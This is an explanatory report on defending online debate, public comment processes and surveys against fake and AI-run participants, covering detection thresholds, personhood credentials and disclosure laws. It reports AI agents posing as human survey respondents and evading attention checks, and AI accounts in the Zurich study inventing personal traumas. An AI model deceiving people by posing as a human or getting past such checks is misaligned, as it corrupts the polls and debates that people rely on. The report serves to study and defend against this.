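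The Breakout Scale measures exposure, not persuasion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question. OpenAI said its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories, is the best evidence that an operation can take up a noticeable part of a debate. In the week after each story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8% of the discussion of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Some of that discussion may have come from people debunking the stories, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Even so, the campaign drew far more attention than hundreds of thousands of tweets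 that got no likes.

Storm-1516 got this attention by paying influencers, who had real accounts and followers of their own, so a bot detector would not flag them. Several influencers who post the same story in the same week might stand out in a search for coordination, but so might several who had copied it from one another. An investigator would need evidence of the payments to tell the two cases apart.

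## How can public deliberation be protected when detection is uncertain?

A platform that sees several influencers post the same story has to decide what to do before anyone finds evidence of payments. It faces the same problem with every account that a detector flags. Waiting may let a machine-generated participant keep posting, while acting may penalize a real person. The platform can weigh these risks with a simple rule.

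### When to act on a flag

Let p be the probability that an account is a machine, C1 the cost of punishing a person and C2 the cost of missing a machine. If the platform acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C2. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If punishing a person is ten times as bad as missing a machine, removing a participant is justified only when the probability that it is a machine exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In the first section's worked example, the detector's flags were right only 27% of the time, so they can't justify removing anyone. Removal at 27% would make sense only if punishing a person were less than about 0.37 times as bad as missing a machine.

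But C1 depends on what the platform does. Someone asked to unlock their phone loses a few seconds, while someone whose account is deleted may lose years of posts and contacts. The next table uses invented costs, with the cost of missing a machine set at 1.

| Measure | Cost to a person wrongly flagged | Probability needed | Is a 27% flag enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to confirm on a phone | 0.02 | 2% | Yes |
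| Limit on posts per hour | 0.1 | 9% | Yes |
| Less amplification | 0.3 | 23% | Barely |
| Public label as a suspected bot | 2 | 67% | No |
| Removal | 10 | 91% | No |

The rule assumes that the measure stops the machine completely. If it removes only a share s of the harm, the threshold rises to C1 / (C1 + s × C2). A posting limit that reduces a machine's harm by 30% would therefore require a 25% probability that the account is a machine, rather than 9%. A flagged account with a 27% probability would only just meet that threshold.

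C2 also varies between accounts. Missing one of the data-centre accounts that Linvill found did little harm, since hardly anyone reacted to their posts. Missing an account with a million followers could do a great deal of harm, and so could wrongly removing a local campaigner in the week before a vote. Platforms should therefore focus their investigators on accounts with large audiences, where both mistakes can do serious harm.

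### From a cheap check to removal

Reddit first looks at signs such as how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). In what the company calls rare cases, it then asks the user to confirm they are human by using Face ID or a passkey, a login credential stored on a device. Engadget reports that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

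The check also produces new evidence. Suppose a platform sends it to all 670 accounts that the example detector flagged, 180 of which are run by machines. If 70% of the machines and 2% of the people fail, that makes 126 machines and about 10 people. Machines are then about 93% of the failures, which just meets the threshold for removal. If 5% of the people fail, perhaps because they have stopped visiting the site or share a computer, the machine share drops to 84% and removal is no longer justified. A platform that removes accounts for failing a check therefore needs to know how often real people fail it.

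A passkey proves only that someone unlocked a device, and one person can do that for many accounts. The Zurich researchers ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview and reviewed the comments by hand, so they could probably have passed passkey checks for all of the accounts in an afternoon.

Showing a suspect account's posts to fewer people is dangerous because users don't know it has happened and so can't object, though it seems mild because the account can keep posting. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a reason when they demote a post, except for deceptive high-volume commercial content.

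Schweitzer and colleagues found that people trust a message much less when they believe a bot posted it. A public "suspected bot" label on a person's account would cause that loss of trust in all their posts, so it needs evidence nearly as strong as removal does. Reddit's [App] label avoids this problem because it goes to accounts that are openly automated.

Platforms can also send doubtful cases to human reviewers. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of hate speech, caps automatic errors at 5% of hateful posts wrongly allowed and 10% of harmless posts wrongly flagged, then chooses the thresholds that send the fewest posts to reviewers. The method would suit bot detection with different caps. Among 10,000 accounts, 200 of them machines, a 10% cap would let a platform automatically flag up to 980 people.

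*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) presents a method that chooses whole sequences of measures and adjusts them as the platform responds. The method had the lowest overall losses in two simulated scenarios, but such a result depends on how the researchers weighted the harms, and there are no agreed weights for bots.

### Appeals and published error rates

Appeals let a platform correct some mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many it made. Suppose the platform removes all 670 flagged accounts, and 30% of the 490 people wrongly removed appeal and win. The platform restores 147 accounts and can report that 78% of its removals stood, even though only 27% were correct. The other 343 people may have given up or never seen the notice.

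A platform could better estimate what share of the accounts it acts on belong to people by fully investigating a random sample of them and publishing the result. It would have to repeat this regularly because the share can change over time, and break the results down by language and political community. The observatory that Schroeder and colleagues propose could check the sampling.

The Digital Services Act provides some of this protection. Platforms must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. They must also give users at least six months to complain, and can't decide complaints by software alone. But accuracy can be high simply because bots are rare, so precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, would be much more informative.

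### How a site can check for a person without learning who

Proof of personhood lets an account show that a distinct human is behind it, ideally without revealing who, so the site doesn't have to guess from the account's posts or behaviour. CAPTCHA puzzles, an early attempt to keep programs out, never showed that two accounts belonged to different people, and they no longer keep programs out either. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that passes every challenge of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs.

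Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a digital credential instead. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes three parties: a user, an issuer that confirms the user is a real person, and a service, such as a forum, that seeks that confirmation. The issuer gives each person at most one credential.

This creates a privacy problem, because the issuer may know the person's name while the forum knows what they post. If both saw the same credential, they could link the name to the posts. Porcelli's design prevents this with a blind signature, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum invented for digital payments. The issuer has a public key, made up of the numbers n and e, and a private key d. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after division by n, gives back the original number.

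1. The user's device picks a random token m and a second random number r, and sends the issuer m × r^e.
2. The issuer checks that the user is an eligible person, then raises what it received to the power d. The result is m^d × r, which it sends back.
3. The device divides by r, which leaves m^d, the issuer's signature on the token.
4. The device shows the forum m and m^d. The forum raises the signature to the power e and checks that it gets m.

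With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a device with the token 5 and r = 2 multiplies 5 by 2^3 to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The forum cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching the token. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the forum only 5 and 14. Because r was random, the issuer's records don't show which user received the token 5. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and sign a scrambled version of the token so that nobody can forge one by working backwards from a signature.

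In Porcelli's design, a person proves their identity to an issuer with a government-issued digital wallet and receives a fixed number of tokens for each period. Their browser uses one token whenever it opens a session on a participating site. One person can therefore appear on a site as multiple visitors, up to the combined token limits of the issuers the site accepts. If a site accepts three issuers that each give a person 50 tokens a month, that person could appear as 150 visitors in a month. This limit is low enough to stop a crawler that fetches millions of pages, but not someone running 34 accounts in a forum.

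A debate needs a stricter version, in which the device computes a pseudonym from the site's name and a secret in the credential. A person always has the same pseudonym on one forum and an unrelated one elsewhere. Each person then has only one identity per forum and can't escape a ban by creating another. Porcelli reports that the European wallets can't enforce this yet, because their current design lets users delete a pseudonym and get a new one. The European Commission has discussed limiting pseudonyms as a defence against troll farms.

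### Who has a credential now

The best-known deployment is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. Its Orb, a metal sphere, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are human and have not registered before. World says it has verified about 18 million people, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a forum that required its credential today would exclude nearly all its members. The app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

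World is now marketing its identity checks to businesses. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that companies using Zoom can check that people on a call are not deepfakes, and that World offers to put Orbs in their offices. Several of the first firms to sign up had bought World's cryptocurrency, directly or through their crypto arms, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World also offers identity tools to banks. Reddit is considering World ID as one way to verify users.

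The European wallets could reach many more people. Every EU member state must offer residents a free one by the end of December 2026, and each wallet holds identity data that the state has issued to one person. From 24 December, services must register before they can query the wallets. Forums would not have to register under Porcelli's design because only the issuer would, but no such issuer exists yet.

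### People who rent out their identity

Idena, a blockchain designed to give each human one account and one vote, shows how a credential can fail. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes at the same moment, so that nobody could easily do it for several accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. The puzzles kept bots from creating fake accounts.

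Operators whom the researchers call puppeteers then paid participants to pass the test and hand over their secret keys, which gave the operators control of the accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 entities, fewer than 0.6% of the total, controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had reason to present the results favorably.

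Unlike Idena, a forum would not pay people to have an account, so fewer people would have a credential ready to rent. But an influence operation could pay people to get one. At $14 a week each, 1,000 rented identities would cost about $14,000 a week, which a government could easily afford and most spammers could not. The operator would also have to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might talk to a journalist. Renting weakens proof of personhood but does not make it useless, because fake accounts cost almost nothing when a forum doesn't require proof of personhood.

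Porcelli acknowledges that a verified person can also post text that an AI wrote. His design treats a program that someone allows to act for them as that person. The credential limits how many participants one person can pose as. A forum that allows each verified person 20 comments a day can hold someone with a chatbot to 20, whereas a limit per account only encourages people to open more accounts. Storm-1516's paid influencers would pass every check, because they are real people with one account each.

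### Exclusion and privacy

Some people can't or won't get a credential because they lack the right documents, live far from an Orb or don't trust the issuer. If they made up 5% of the 9,800 real members in the running example, requiring a credential would shut out 490 people, as many as the detector wrongly flagged. Migrants without papers and people without smartphones would be among the first excluded. An optional credential, which might raise a posting limit, would do less harm.

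*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that identity-based systems expose people to exclusion, identity loss or theft, and coercion. It considers an alternative, the pseudonym party, where people gather at the same time and each receives one anonymous token. Participants don't need identity documents, but they must attend in person.

The mathematics alone does not guarantee privacy. Porcelli concedes that if the state runs the issuer, or gets its records, it learns who holds tokens and how often they renew them, though not what they read. The state can also cut a person off by revoking their identity data. An issuer and a site working together could compare when people fetch and spend tokens. Biometric systems add another risk, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. In 2024 regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop scanning people.

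### Laws that require disclosure

Governments have also tried requiring operators to identify their machines. The EU's main rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, explains that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and that synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry machine-readable marks. Providers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. The EU postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* notes that the transparency duties are largely unchanged.

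Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, or if the use is personal and non-professional. Someone can therefore post an AI-drafted opinion about their town without a label, but a consultancy that posts as invented townspeople must label its text.

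The United States has no general federal rule requiring bots to disclose that they are bots. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Operators who clearly disclose the bot don't violate the law. It covers only accounts on which all or nearly all of the posts are automated, so an operator who approves each AI comment by hand could argue that it doesn't apply. It also doesn't clearly cover a bot that argues about a data-centre permit, since no election is involved. Laws in Utah and Maine deal with businesses that use AI to talk to customers.

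Covert operators ignore all of these laws because a disclosed influence operation would fail. Fines do little to deter people whom investigators usually can't identify, especially if they work for a foreign government. Covert operators can also avoid machine-readable marks by running their own model. The laws will mostly affect companies that would have been fairly honest anyway. But they still help platforms, which can remove an undisclosed bot for breaking the rule without showing that its posts were false. The laws may also lead readers to assume that every unlabelled account is a person. Psychologists have found a similar effect with news, where warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

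### The case for anonymity and for AI help

Measures against fake participants also burden people who have good reasons to hide their names, such as an employee who criticises an employer or someone who has left a violent partner. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The rule led websites to collect personal data that could be stolen, and in 2011 hackers took the data of about 35 million users from one of the country's biggest internet companies. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, having found no meaningful fall in illegal posts.

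Reddit's Steve Huffman says the company wants to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", as quoted by Slashdot. Credentials with blind signatures or site-specific pseudonyms could do this, and they are much easier to defend than a real-name rule. They would not stop a verified person from inventing a trauma, as the Zurich researchers' accounts did. But people could do that long before language models existed, and preventing it does not justify exposing every genuine survivor.

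People who write with AI's help also deserve protection. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) says ordinary people using AI, not bad actors, caused the rise in complaints to the US consumer finance bureau. If a bank has overcharged someone, the complaint is just as valid when a chatbot phrased it. Handling five times as many complaints is a real problem for the bureau, but rejecting the AI-written ones would mostly punish people who had found it hard to complain before. A fairer rule would require a person to take responsibility for each message and limit how many each person can send.

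### Public comments on new rules

Fake participants do the most damage where officials or journalists treat the number of messages as a measure of opinion. In the United States, federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider comments from anyone.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received about 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Producing them took software and lists of names, but no language model. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under fake names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Investigators never found the source of another 1.6 million supporting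 the rules. The broadband industry paid for a campaign supporting repeal, and three marketing companies that worked on it agreed to a $4.4 million settlement.

Newer cases involve text that is harder to recognise as mass-produced. In 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, Southern California's air regulator, narrowly rejected rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters after a flood of emails opposing them. Its staff found the language and metadata suspicious and contacted roughly 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. With so few replies, the true share of contacted senders who had not sent a comment could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, and the people who replied may not have been typical. The regulator did not conclude that AI had written the emails.

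In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate two alleged campaigns against air-quality rules. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), which reproduces an announcement of the request, describes more than 20,000 comments as AI-generated. The regulator's own finding is less definite. An investigation could settle the more important question of whether the named senders had agreed to take part, which text detectors cannot determine.

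Impersonation was also the problem in a 2026 case about 401(k) plans, the main workplace retirement accounts in the US. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a Trump administration proposal and found some under the names of dead people. Checking names against death records is much more reliable than judging comments by their prose.

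Comment totals can be wrong even without any fake comments. Until September 2026, the federal website Regulations.gov let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules, but the true figure was about 164,000.

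### Weighing arguments instead of totals

The law doesn't require agencies to count comments. In *How Many Comments is a Lot*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act focuses on the substance of distinct arguments. A million copies of one argument should therefore count as one argument. The total is still a rough gauge of public feeling and attracts news coverage, so campaigners have a reason to inflate it even if the agency ignores it.

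The substance of comments affects rules. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to 17,198 proposed rules and finds that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt wording from commenters 11% to 26% of the time. About a third of the time, commenters contribute specialised knowledge. Weighing arguments instead of counting comments is therefore not a complete defence, because an operator can have a language model write 500 different technical objections, and staff will have to read each of them.

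AI may also narrow the range of arguments that agencies hear. *DOCKET* asked models how proposed rules should change and compared their answers with real comments. The models mostly repeated points that government bodies and companies had made, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Asking them to play a particular kind of person didn't change this. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a comment from scratch may therefore send the agency an argument it has already heard from industry. Telling the chatbot what they think and asking only for clearer wording avoids most of this risk.

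Agencies are using AI to read comments too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Such a tool saves time, but it reduces arguments to a tally, which fake comments distort. Officials could more safely use AI to group similar arguments and then read the best example of each.

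Some agencies are considering systems that screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Relying on text detectors for this would be a mistake, because they would reject comments from real people who had help with their writing and accept human-written templates submitted under stolen names. H.R. 9643, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would give each agency a year to set a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments. This would at least make agencies state their rules in advance.

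### Surveys that machines answer

Opinion surveys are supposed to avoid the weaknesses of open comments by choosing whom to ask. Many now recruit people through online platforms that pay for each completed questionnaire, and AI agents can fill in the questionnaires. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks while playing a consistent character. In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, adding between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the predicted winner, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). So few would have been enough because the race was close, and in a poll of 1,500 people a lead of one percentage point is 15 people.

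Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often AI agents answer online surveys. They put 12 tests into a questionnaire and first gave it to 211 people in person, which provided the ground truth that most bot research lacks. Five tests worked well. The best one analysed typing, including whether it was unnaturally fast or even. Others asked for knowledge that few humans have, or hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Every commercial AI agent working from simple instructions failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people tested in person.

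The table shows how many respondents failed on each platform and what the prevalence formula gives if the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people.

| Platform | Failed at least one test | Estimated share of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12.2% |
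| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| CloudResearch's MTurk service | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Prolific's rate did not differ reliably from that of the people tested in person. The estimates could be too high, because people at home may paste in text or look up answers, which nobody did in front of a research assistant. They could also be too low, because the tests caught ChatGPT's browser agent only 67% of the time when a person helped it with the survey. At that detection rate, the MTurk estimate would be about 60%.

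The contamination changed the results. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person average could have been due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent to beat them. The tests never caught it, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. The researchers conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common. Their argument is convincing for people who want to make money from surveys, but much less so for someone who wants to sway a poll, because 52 answers would cost only about $324. Getting 52 accounts past a platform's enrolment checks would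 be harder, so identity checks at enrolment probably protect polls better than tests in the questionnaire.

Neither method stops real participants from getting their answers from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but survey companies can't assume that verified participants wrote their own answers.

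### Choosing participants by lottery

An institution can also choose participants itself instead of relying on whoever turns up. For a citizens' panel, organisers invite people at random, usually by post, and choose a group from those who accept so that it resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the subject over several days and vote on recommendations. Fake accounts don't gain an operator any seats, because the invitations go to home addresses.

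| Remedy | What it prevents | What gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing arguments | Inflated totals and copied comments | Many different AI-written arguments | Staff time |
| Verified participation | Invented and stolen names, and one person posing as many | Rented identities, paid supporters and AI text from real people | Excludes people without a credential |
| Randomly selected panel | Floods of messages, whether fake or real | Pressure on members and biased recruitment | Slow, with few seats |

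Most people invited to join a citizens' panel decline. Climate Assembly UK sent about 30,000 letters for its 2020 meetings, received fewer than 2,000 replies and seated 108 people. If those who accept are more interested in politics than their neighbours, balancing the group by age or region can't fully correct the bias. A panel of 100 is also too small to measure opinion precisely. Even with perfectly random selection, a 50% vote would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Panels are better for finding out what ordinary people conclude once they have had time to think.

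Panel members also read social media at home between sessions, so an online campaign that creates a false consensus can still reach them. And an agency can't convene a panel for each of the thousands of rules in the *DOCKET* collection. Panels make most sense for a few contested questions of principle. Judging comments by their arguments suits technical rules, where one engineer's comment may be more useful than 10,000 signatures. Verified participation suits petitions and online votes, where the total matters most.

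Ireland combined two of these remedies. A citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected members recommended in 2017 that parliament should have the power to legislate on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. The assembly's organisers later had to drop seven replacement members whom a recruiter had found through friends and relatives. In the referendum, an electoral register limited each person to one vote, and unmarked ballot papers kept their choices secret.
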